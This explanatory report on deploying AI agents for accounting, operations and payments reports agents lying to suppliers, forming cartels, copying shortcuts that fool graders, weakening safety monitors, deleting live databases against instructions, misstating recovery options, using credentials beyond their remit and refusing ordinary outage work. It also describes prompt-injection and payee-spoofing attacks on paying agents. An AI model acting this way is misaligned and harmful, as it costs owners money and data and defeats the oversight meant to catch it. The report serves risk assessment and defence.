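If lying offers some advantage on 1 per cent of invoices, and the agent lies in 30 per cent of those cases, it lies on 0.3 per cent of all invoices. Suppose the company then runs short of cash and the share of invoices where lying offers an advantage rises to 20 per cent. An unchanged agent, which still lies in 30 per cent of such cases, now lies on 6 per cent of all invoices, twenty times the earlier rate.

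Vaid found an even larger jump after collecting 20,111 submissions from agents based on six models across 17 experiments. In one experiment, 4 per cent of agents broke the rules when the shared records contained only legitimate work, but 94 per cent did when the records contained a colleague's shortcut that the grading system had accepted. A tester who used only clean records would have reported the 4 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 per cent over several rounds after one planted violation, although warnings from honest agents slowed the spread.

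Some kinds of fraud also need a partner, so testing an agent alone can't show whether it would take part in them. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents run farms, roasters and shops that trade with one another, each trying to maximise its own income. Two of these firms could sell the same goods back and forth to inflate their revenue.

A model that stays honest under one temptation may not do so under another. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut, yet it lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, but it joined a cartel in every Arena game.

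GPT-6 Astra's record is just as uneven. It never lied in Vending-Bench 2, and in a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* it stayed within its authorised target in every case, while GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time. But in simulated cybersecurity work, it used fake identities to deceive developers, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

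A company should therefore test for misconduct in the situations its own agent will face, and compare the results with and without pressure to make a profit. The furniture maker could give its agent an overdue timber invoice and an email from the supplier asking when the money will arrive. The company would have plenty of cash in half the runs, while in the rest, paying would make the agent miss its monthly target. A clerk could then count the replies in which the agent falsely claimed to have paid.

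## How agents perform in finance work and computer operations

Many companies already give agents specific jobs, such as sorting transactions or monitoring servers, though few would let one run a whole business. Performance can differ greatly between jobs in the same department. Models can sort transactions more accurately than outsourced accountants, but they rarely complete harder month-end accounting tasks without an error. In computer operations, several serious accidents have happened when an agent doing a routine task had access to a live database.

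### Sorting transactions

Bookkeepers assign each transaction to a category, such as rent or raw materials. Digits, which sells accounting software, tested leading models, outsourced accountants and its own product on the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers. According to Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, the leading models did better than the outsourced accountants.

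DualEntry, another accounting software company, tested 19 models on 101 kinds of accounting work. The best model got 77.3 per cent right, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. ERP News reported that models scored above 90 per cent on sorting transactions and writing journal entries, but much lower on complex work such as the month-end close. Both companies sell products meant to improve on general models, so they benefit if those models look useful but incomplete.

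### Closing the books

At the end of each month, accountants "close the books". They check that every transaction is recorded, that the company's records match those of its bank and suppliers, and that each cost falls in the right month. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks of this kind. The researchers work at Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, and Ramp, which sells finance software. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks, which are based on ten fictional companies, and listed the criteria that a correct answer must meet. A typical task requires the agent to find and read seven or eight files.

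Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 per cent of the criteria.

| Type of task | What the agent does | Criteria met by Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Compares two records and explains or corrects the differences | 59.4% |
| Data entry | Records bills, invoices and other transactions | 58.6% |
| Variance analysis | Explains why results differ from the budget or an earlier period | 56.8% |
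| Schedules and accruals | Works out which costs belong in which month | 51.0% |

A company needs an answer that meets all the criteria. Each model attempted each task eight times. The best model got only 21.5 per cent of tasks entirely right at least once, and no model got more than 2.6 per cent entirely right all eight times.

The 2.6 per cent figure probably makes agents look less consistent than they are. An AI judge graded the answers, and in a check against human experts it wrongly rejected about one in 40 of the criteria that an answer met. The median task has ten criteria. If these errors were independent, a perfect answer to such a task would get full marks about 77 per cent of the time, and eight perfect answers would all get full marks only about 13 per cent of the time. The 21.5 per cent figure is more trustworthy, because a model needs full marks only once.

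Ordinary bookkeeping is also easier than this test. Benchek and colleagues chose tasks from sets on which three leading models had scored badly. They left out tasks that required the agent to ask a person a question.

Most of the 74 poor attempts by the three best models failed because of faulty reasoning, and none failed because of trouble using the tools. Typically, the agent found the right documents and then misapplied them. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. That mistake could lead a real charity to spend the money without authority.

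Another attempt shows that matching records can still be wrong. Muse Spark 1.1 compared two records of the costs that a law firm had advanced for its clients. Both showed zero, so the agent reported that they agreed. But it missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that somebody had recorded in a different account.

A scaffold with extra checks and helper agents, modelled on Ramp's own, raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Better tools had helped Anthropic's office shopkeeper much more, perhaps because it had lacked basic information such as each item's cost. The accounting agents usually had the information they needed.

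Spending more on computing helped some models. When the researchers raised the spending limit from $1 to $50 a task, the share of criteria that Claude Fable 5 met rose from 11.8 to 55.2 per cent, at an average cost of $32.36 per attempt. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four points of that score for $5.25.

### Whether errors build up from month to month

Each month's books start from the previous month's closing balances, so an undetected error carries forward. In 2025, the research company Penrose gave models a year of financial data from a real software business and compared their books with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's at the end of the first month, but their performance declined over the year.

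How quickly errors grow depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose an agent adds an error of 1 per cent to a balance each month. If each error is as likely to be too high as too low, the balance will typically be about 3.5 per cent out after a year, because the total of random errors grows with the square root of the number of months. If the agent misreads the same kind of bill every month and always errs in the same direction, the balance will be 12 per cent out. An accountant who corrects the balance each month can stop errors from building up, but this work reduces the saving from using an agent.

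Newer models may do better than those Penrose tested. *APEX-Accounting* can't show whether they do, because it includes each company's state at only a single month-end.

### Why trading is harder to test

A bookkeeping entry is right or wrong, but a good trade can lose money and a foolish one can make a fortune. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and its yearly results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. The number of years needed to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its record is not luck is roughly:

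(1.96 × 20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 61

Testing an agent on old prices is faster than testing it in live markets, but the model may have learned from its training data how those prices later moved. A profitable three-month trial is therefore very weak evidence that an agent can trade well.

### Watching systems and writing code

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimates that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

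Agents also improved on longer tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Their success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

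A low success rate can still save time if checking is quick. Suppose a person needs time T to do a task and time c to check an agent's attempt, and redoes the task whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the person spends an average of c + (1 − q)T on each task. The agent saves time when:

c < qT

For an agent with a 25 per cent success rate to save time, checking its work must take less than a quarter as long as doing it. Automatic tests can often check code that quickly. Monitoring is harder to check, because an agent that misses a fault raises no alarm, and a person would have to watch the same training run to notice the miss. So leaving an agent alone with monitoring, where it succeeds 79 per cent of the time, may be riskier than leaving it alone with code that nobody will use until it passes good tests.

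An agent's access also matters. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In July, the company had shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### Diagnosing and repairing outages

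Engineers measure the reliability of an online service in "nines". A service with four nines works 99.99 per cent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. An agent that repairs faults overnight could help a company meet that target, but if it caused a day-long outage, it would use up about 27 years of allowed downtime.

Diagnosing a fault is much safer than repairing it, because an agent only has to read. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), agents investigate recordings of 754 faults of 57 types. Testers score both the diagnosis and the evidence the agent gathered, so they can distinguish a lucky guess from a sound investigation. But a repair can't change a recording, so the test can't show whether an agent would make an outage worse.

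*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' repairs on 20 tasks built from real open-source software. For each task, the researchers start a working application on a temporary group of servers, introduce a fault and send the application steady requests. They then check that the application works, that its performance is stable and that the agent made the repair safely, so an agent that restarted a service by wiping its data should fail.

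Some models refused tasks in *Incident-Arena* on cybersecurity grounds. A refusal during an outage costs the company money until an engineer takes over, whereas if the furniture maker's agent refuses an invoice, a clerk can handle it the next morning.

Real systems also change whenever engineers release new code. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) therefore tests agents continuously on a changing system, which resembles the job a company would give them more closely than a set of separate emergencies does.

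### Replit's deleted database and Operator's eggs

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which had permission to change the app's live database. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit had not separated the live database from the one used for development, so a mistake during development could affect real data. The agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit then began separating the two databases automatically.

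That February, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, had asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. Using his account with the grocery service Instacart, the agent bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before making purchases, but nothing outside the model blocked the order when Operator failed to ask. The loss was trivial, but the same fault could cost far more in a company's purchasing account.

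### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test copy of the system. According to Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account with its cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database along with the backups stored beside it.

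The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That fits the facts, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. A Railway employee had explained this gap to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about data lost on 13 April. Crane wrote that customers could not restrict what their keys did. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that keys with narrower permissions existed, but admitted that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious.

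The next day, the rental firms had no record of people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests sent by software.

### An approved command at DataTalks.Club

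Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, lost his database in early 2026 after approving the command that deleted it. He had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to his Amazon cloud systems and turned off its requests for permission. He described the accident in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*:

1. **A missing list.** Grigorev managed his systems with Terraform, a program that keeps a list of everything it controls. The list was still on his old laptop, so Terraform began creating duplicates of systems he already had.
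2. **A clean-up.** He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. **A swap.** He copied the old list across, and the agent unpacked it into the folder it was working in. Terraform's list now included the live systems.
4. **The command.** The agent suggested deleting everything on the list at once. Grigorev agreed, because he thought it still contained only duplicates.

The command destroyed the live database and its automatic backups. The database held years of course data, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon had kept a copy that Grigorev could not see, and took about 24 hours to restore it. He had to buy a more expensive support plan before he could report the problem.

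Grigorev does not blame the agent, which had earlier advised him to keep his new project separate. He has since turned on deletion protection and stores a nightly backup that Terraform does not control.

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data because a cloud provider held copies that the customer didn't know about. However, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. So a more capable model can still make this mistake when it has access to live data.

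### Why incident counts are not failure rates

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker involved. As with the Stockholm café's bad orders, calculating a failure rate would require the total number of actions. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million actions, and about one in 53 million if they came from 10 billion.

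The number of cases is also uncertain. Companies have good reasons to keep such accidents quiet, while a founder who lost a database because of an AI can attract a large audience by talking about it. A rise in reported cases could mean that agents are getting worse, that more companies are using them, or that journalists have become more interested.

A count of incidents also doesn't show whether people would do better than agents. Engineers deleted live databases long before agents existed. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted one by accident, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data.

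A company can calculate its own agent's rate of harmful errors by logging everything the agent does, but it has to divide by the right total. Dividing one deleted database by ten million harmless file reads would make almost any agent look safe. It is better to divide by the number of times the agent could have deleted something important.

### What makes a job suitable for an agent

A job is easier to hand over to an agent when someone can check the results with little effort, the company can undo mistakes, and the rules stay the same. The table applies these criteria to the jobs discussed above.

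| Job | Cheap to check? | Possible to undo? | Stable rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting transactions | Yes, by rechecking a sample | Usually, until the company files its accounts | Mostly |
| Paying matched invoices | Yes, against the order and delivery record | Not once the transfer settles | Mostly |
| Closing the books | Partly, because matching records can be wrong | Usually, until the company files its accounts | Partly, because many entries need judgement |
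| Watching servers | False alarms are, but missed faults are not | Nothing to undo if the agent can only read | No, because software changes often |
| Repairing an outage | Partly, because a working service may have lost data | Only with separate backups | No |
| Trading | No | Only at the current price | No |

**Checkable results** matter most, because a company can undo a mistake only if somebody notices it. Railway's 48-hour delay would not help a customer who discovered a deletion after a week. Checks must also cover the right thing. The law firm's two records agreed, so comparing their totals would not have revealed the missing $23,500.

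A company can learn from an agent's failures with little harm if the agent's actions are reversible. But whether the company can undo a mistake depends on the agent's access as well as its job. PocketOS discovered this when an agent doing routine work on a test system found a key to the live system.

Stable rules make past tests a better guide to future work and allow new tests to be generated. In *FinBalance* (2026), a program creates invoices and other documents from human-written accounting rules, adds misleading or contradictory documents, and calculates the correct entries. A company could use this method to produce thousands of test cases without paying a clerk to work out each answer, although invented documents may be tidier than real ones.

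Many jobs include both steps that have these traits and steps that don't, so a company can divide the work between agents and people. The furniture maker could let an agent sort transactions and match invoices while a clerk releases the payments. A software company could let an agent diagnose outages with read-only access and leave the repairs to an engineer.

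## Whether hard limits can contain mistakes and fraud

Even when a clerk releases the payments, an agent usually has some access it could misuse. Hard limits, which software outside the model enforces, restrict the damage whether the agent is careless, dishonest or under a thief's control. They work very well against large payments to strangers but much less well against bad purchases from approved sellers. A spending cap also doesn't stop the agent from agreeing to a contract or giving away a secret.

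### Why fraud differs from error

An agent's failure rate on legitimate invoices is a poor guide to its losses from fraud, because a thief picks the invoices most likely to fool the agent and can keep using any trick that works.

Resisting most attacks may not be enough, because a thief may need only to send an email to make another attempt. Suppose the furniture maker's agent resists 99 per cent of attempts to trick it, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300.

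Attackers mainly use prompt injection and persuasion. Prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in an invoice, can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the outsider's text as one stream of words, with no reliable way to tell which words carry authority. In persuasion, attackers talk to the agent and may claim to be a manager or invent an emergency. Reporters used persuasion to empty the Wall Street Journal's vending machine.

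A spending cap is immune to both approaches, because it depends only on the amount, and no story can change that.

### How often attacks on paying agents succeed

In 2026, a public contest offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk a simulated bank's agent into sending money to forbidden recipients. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models. In half of the setups, software checked each payment against a list of approved payees and other rules before it went out.

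Where the rules allowed only approved payees, the models without the check paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 tests, or 0.18 per cent. With the check, they never did so in 69,297 tests. In 25,370 of those tests, they successfully paid an approved payee, so the check wasn't simply blocking every payment.

Attackers succeeded much more often than the 0.18 per cent average when they made it look as if an earlier check had already cleared the payee. When Uchibeke replayed their full conversations, this trick worked in 111 of 1,441 tests, or 7.7 per cent, about 42 times the average. A thief who knew these results would use it rather than claim to have authority, which was the most common tactic but worked only 18 times in about 36,600 tests.

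Uchibeke founded the company that sells the check, but also released the data so others can recount the results. The perfect score is plausible because comparing a recipient with a list is simple for software. The score doesn't establish that the approved payments were justified, because the attackers' messages prompted all of them and Uchibeke did not judge whether each one was legitimate.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) examined what happens when the seller is dishonest. Twelve models bought data from simulated sellers, using small amounts of real digital currency. The table shows the results for five of the models.

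| Model | Passed tasks on buying within a budget | Passed tasks with dishonest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows that an agent can manage a budget perfectly and still be easy to cheat. When sellers asked it to pay again for data it had already bought, it paid all nine times, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. Together, the 12 models tested paid such repeat charges in 52 of 108 cases.

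A spending cap would rarely catch these charges, which were often a fraction of a cent. But a simple program could catch repeat charges and prices above the seller's own list by comparing each request with past receipts and that list. These two types made up 112 of the 141 scams that worked.

GPT-6 Astra's perfect record covers only 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, each run once. By the rule of three, its true failure rate on similar tasks could be up to about 11 per cent. The simulated sellers also did not adapt to the agent, as a real thief could.

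Attacks succeed far more often when they aim for something other than a forbidden payment. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), text planted in industrial documents corrupted the models' output in 65 per cent of 3,000 trials, and in 63 per cent of those involving procurement. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) found that attempts to extract money or favours from customer service agents worked best in airline support, where about 56 per cent succeeded. These figures don't measure how often payments were stolen, but if one agent copies a false price into the furniture maker's records, another may later pay it without any further attack.

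### What each limit stops and misses

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | One enormous payment | Many smaller ones |
| Daily or monthly cap | A rapid series of payments | A slow drain that stays under the cap |
| Approved payees | Payments to strangers | False or repeated bills from an approved payee |
| Single-use card number | Later charges to the same number | A bad first purchase |
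| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the agent's job | Misuse of actions the job requires |
| Delay before settlement | Bad payments that someone notices in time | Bad payments that nobody checks |
| Test copy of a system | Damage to live data during development | Damage by an agent that finds a way into the live system |
| Backups | Permanent loss of data | Theft of data, and anything recorded since the last backup |
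| Automatic shut-off | Further losses after an alarm | Losses before the alarm |

A list of **approved payees** protects a company only if the agent cannot change it, for example by replacing the timber supplier's bank details. The list must therefore include each payee's account number as well as its name, and someone other than the agent must control changes.

**Single-use card numbers** have a similar weakness. A seller who keeps the number can't charge it twice, and a thief who steals it after the purchase can't use it. But if the agent can create a new number at any time, a dishonest seller can ask the agent to pay again.

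To keep an agent's permissions narrow, someone has to check what each password or key allows. PocketOS's agent found a key with far more power than the company's founder realised. The company also had a test copy and backups, but these failed along with the permissions because all three depended on the same account.

**A delay before settlement** gives the company time to cancel a payment that would otherwise be irreversible, but only if someone checks the payment during the delay. The furniture maker could hold every first payment to a new or changed account for 48 hours and call the supplier on a number it already had. Holding every payment would be safer but could make some bills late.

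**Automatic shut-off** needs a trigger that raises few false alarms. Suppose one of the wholesaler's 10,000 monthly payments is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90 per cent of frauds but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest payments. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one, and freezing the account every time would stop the company's payments about three times a day. Repeated refusals may be a better trigger. When Uchibeke's agents had no permission to pay anyone, they still attempted 9,385 payments in 4,960 tests, often trying again after a refusal.

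The shut-off must also leave things in a safe state, a tested condition that a system falls back to when it cannot continue. A frozen bank account is usually safe for a day, but a server whose repair has stopped halfway may not be. An agent that repairs servers therefore needs a tested way to restore the earlier version.

### The most a capped agent can lose

Consider an agent that buys office supplies, with a cap of $200 per transaction and $1,000 per day. A thief takes control of it for three days before the company notices. The most it can spend is:

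$1,000 per day × 3 days = $3,000

The thief needs at least five payments a day, or 15 in all, to take the full amount. The $200 cap doesn't reduce the total in this case, but it forces the thief to make more payments, which gives the company more chances to notice.

The result depends on how the bank defines a day. If the cap resets at midnight and the attack lasts from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday, the attack spans four calendar days and the maximum loss is $4,000. A cap on any 24-hour period limits the loss to $3,000. The calculation also assumes that the agent has only one account. With two cards, each with its own $1,000 cap, it could lose twice as much.

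How quickly the company notices matters as much as the cap. The thief could take $7,000 if the company checks its statement weekly, or $30,000 if it checks monthly. Delaying settlement also reduces the loss. If the bank held payments for 48 hours, a company that discovered the attack at the end of the third day could cancel nearly all the payments from the last two days and lose about $1,000.

The furniture maker's limits of $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per month are much looser than they look. With no daily cap, a thief could take the whole $50,000 in ten payments within minutes. An attack that began late on the last day of a month could take $100,000 by the next morning.

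The company can use this arithmetic without knowing how often attacks succeed. If the office supplies agent saves $500 a month, it pays for itself as long as a full $3,000 loss happens less than once every six months. The company can also decide in advance whether it could survive the worst case. It couldn't make either judgement if the agent had unlimited access to its bank account.

Tighter caps reduce the agent's usefulness as well as the possible loss. An agent with a $200 cap could pay very few timber bills, and a clerk would have to handle the rest.

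### Following a purchase through Google's payment scheme

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules that lets shops and payment companies check what a shopper has allowed an agent to buy. In April 2026, Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure sign-in, and released a version that allows purchases with no person present. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation in early 2026, so AP2 is better evidence of how companies hope to limit agents than of how well those limits work.

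AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection at present. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, developers must therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. One of its examples, the purchase of a pair of shoes, works like this:

1. **The shopper signs.** A screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved, shows the terms. The agent may buy one pair of a particular shoe from one named shop for up to $200. The shopper approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software creates two signed permissions called mandates. One covers the goods and the other covers the payment. Both name the agent's digital key and expire after an hour.
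2. **The agent shops.** It finds the shoes for $199, and the shop sends it a signed description of the order.
3. **The agent commits.** It signs two more mandates for this exact order and attaches the shopper's originals.
4. **The wallet checks the payment.** A digital wallet or similar service compares the amount and the payee with the shopper's limits. If they match, it issues a payment token for this order.
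5. **The shop checks the order.** It confirms that this is the order it described and that the shopper permitted these goods from this shop.
6. **The processor takes the payment.** The shop's payment company confirms that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the payment company then issue signed receipts.

The mandates and receipts remain as a record. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the document it refers to, so if anyone later changed the price or the goods, the document would no longer match its fingerprint. In a dispute, the parties can use the record to show what the shopper permitted and what the shop agreed to sell. But AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not specify how to resolve the dispute or how long the record must be kept.

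The scheme's spending limits also have a gap. A dishonest agent might use the same $200 permission for several orders before it expired. AP2 forbids this and allows wallets and payment companies to reject the extra orders, but doesn't require them to. If none of them did, the agent could buy five pairs of shoes at $199 each, spending $995. A company using AP2 should check that its wallet tracks each permission's use and rejects extra orders.

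A limit can be set to the wrong amount even if everyone enforces it. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives a limit of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a cap 100 times too high.

### What a valid signature cannot prove

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved particular terms, but not that the agent understood what the shopper wanted, that the price was fair or that the seller was honest. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge in its summary.

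Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, demonstrated the difference with a shopping agent built on AP2. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes and planted instructions in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the product clearly conflicted with the shopper's request. All the signatures remained valid because the attack changed the agent's choice before anyone signed.

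The experiment was small and used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The shopper also still had to approve the final order and could have rejected the shoes. (The quality of such approvals is a separate problem.)

When no person is present, AP2's limits would stop some of these attacks. An agent with permission to buy one particular shoe cannot buy another. The protection is weaker when the request requires judgement. AP2's documentation describes a shopper who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but to check the location it needs a list of acceptable seats, which the agent drafts. A confused or compromised agent could write its mistake into the terms that the shopper signs.

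A signature also can't show who was in control. If a thief steals the agent's key and an unexpired mandate, the thief's orders look the same as legitimate ones. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, acknowledges in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

### What slips past a spending cap

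**Contracts.** Suppose the furniture maker's agent agrees by email to buy $4,000 of timber a month for a year. This creates a $48,000 obligation, but each payment is below the $5,000 cap, the supplier is on the approved list, and the bills match a real order. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict what the agent can agree to, for example by telling suppliers in writing that only a named manager can accept new terms.

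**Illegal agreements.** PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that looks for the lowest price and agrees with rival buyers' agents on a maximum price to pay suppliers. Such an agreement could break competition law, but it would never trigger a spending cap because it would reduce the company's spending.

**Disclosed data.** In a second attack, Debi and colleagues got their shopping agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials, though no money moved. After such a leak, a real company might have to notify its customers, and a thief could use stolen bank details or supplier lists for later frauds. The best protection is to keep the data out of the agent's reach, because refunds and backups can't make it secret again.

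A cap limits each company's loss but not the total when many agents fail together. If one attack worked on 2,000 companies using the same agent, each with a maximum loss of $3,000, the total could reach $6 million. Each company's loss would be manageable, but the vendor or a shared bank could face all the claims at once. Using different models may limit the spread. In Uchibeke's tests, no attack that got money to a forbidden payee worked on more than five of the 14 models.

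### Who bears the loss

An agent can't pay compensation. Under existing US law it can't bear legal responsibility, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The loss must therefore fall on the agent's owner, a bank, the seller or the company that built it.

In the United States and the United Kingdom, how payment laws apply depends largely on whether the customer authorised the payment. These laws were written for people and fit AI agents badly.

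| What happened to a consumer | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used stolen details | The customer loses at most $50 on a credit card. For a bank account the limit is also $50 after a prompt report, but it rises with delay. | The bank normally refunds the payment, though the customer may bear up to £35, or more after gross negligence. |
| The customer's own agent paid the wrong person or amount | The customer usually bears the loss. | It is unclear whether the customer consented to the payment. |
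| A thief tricked the payer into making a bank transfer | The customer usually bears the loss. | Banks must usually reimburse the victim, but it is unclear whether tricking an agent counts. |
| A seller failed to deliver | The customer can dispute a credit card charge. | The credit card company shares the seller's liability for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. |

Regulation E, the main US rule on consumers' electronic bank transfers, does not protect customers from payments by someone they have given access until they tell the bank to withdraw it. A customer who gives an agent a bank login may therefore lose protection even when the agent exceeds its instructions. The rule also defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another "person" starts, and an AI agent is not a person in law. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky".

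UK rules give more protection to people who are tricked into sending money to thieves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims who paid by bank transfer, up to a limit that was £85,000 per claim when the scheme began. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, but it was designed for cases where a person is deceived. A customer whose agent believed a false invoice would have to argue that the thief had deceived the customer as well as the agent.

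Companies have less protection than consumers in both countries. In the US, Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Under the state laws that govern most business wire transfers, a company usually bears the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. An agent with valid credentials would pass that procedure even while following a thief's instructions. In the UK, a furniture maker with 30 employees would be too large for the reimbursement scheme, so the cap may be its only dependable protection.

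Another difficulty is that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer told it to buy. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference discussed this problem. AP2's signed mandates could provide the missing evidence, but they can't settle who should pay when an agent stays within its permissions and still buys the wrong thing.

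Banks can also use their terms to pass losses on to customers. California is examining whether major banks do this unfairly to people who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). The outcome could affect how well banks design their limits. Banks have little financial reason to offer daily caps or 48-hour holds if customers bear all the losses, but they may prefer to block agents if they have to bear all the losses themselves.

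## Whether human approval is a working safeguard

A person can often tell a sensible purchase from a foolish one, which a spending cap can't do. If a clerk at the furniture maker checks every payment before it goes out, an agent that gets one invoice in 20 wrong can still be useful, because it reads and matches the invoices and she catches its mistakes. She may also notice things that software would let through, such as a year-long timber contract made up of small, permitted payments.

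This case for approval assumes that the reviewer notices most mistakes. Decades of research on automation and recent experiments with AI agents give good reason to doubt that.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which machines do the routine work and a person watches for trouble. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the system is doing it properly. If the computer works faster and weighs more information than a person can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

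Boredom makes monitoring harder. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can copy down readings without taking them in, just as a clerk can click "approve" without taking in the request.

People also lose skills they don't use. A clerk who hasn't processed an invoice herself for two years may have forgotten what a normal one from the timber supplier looks like. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the most spending on operator training.

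### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this kind of inattention on 24 adults, who steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes, and participants had to catch any that the computer missed.

For one group, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, 14 of 16 for some participants and 9 for others. For a second group, it alternated between these two levels. People in the second group were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults the computer missed, while the first group's rate stayed low. Within the first group, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 faults or 9. People seem to have stopped looking because the computer's performance was constant,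 even when it missed 7 of the 16 faults.

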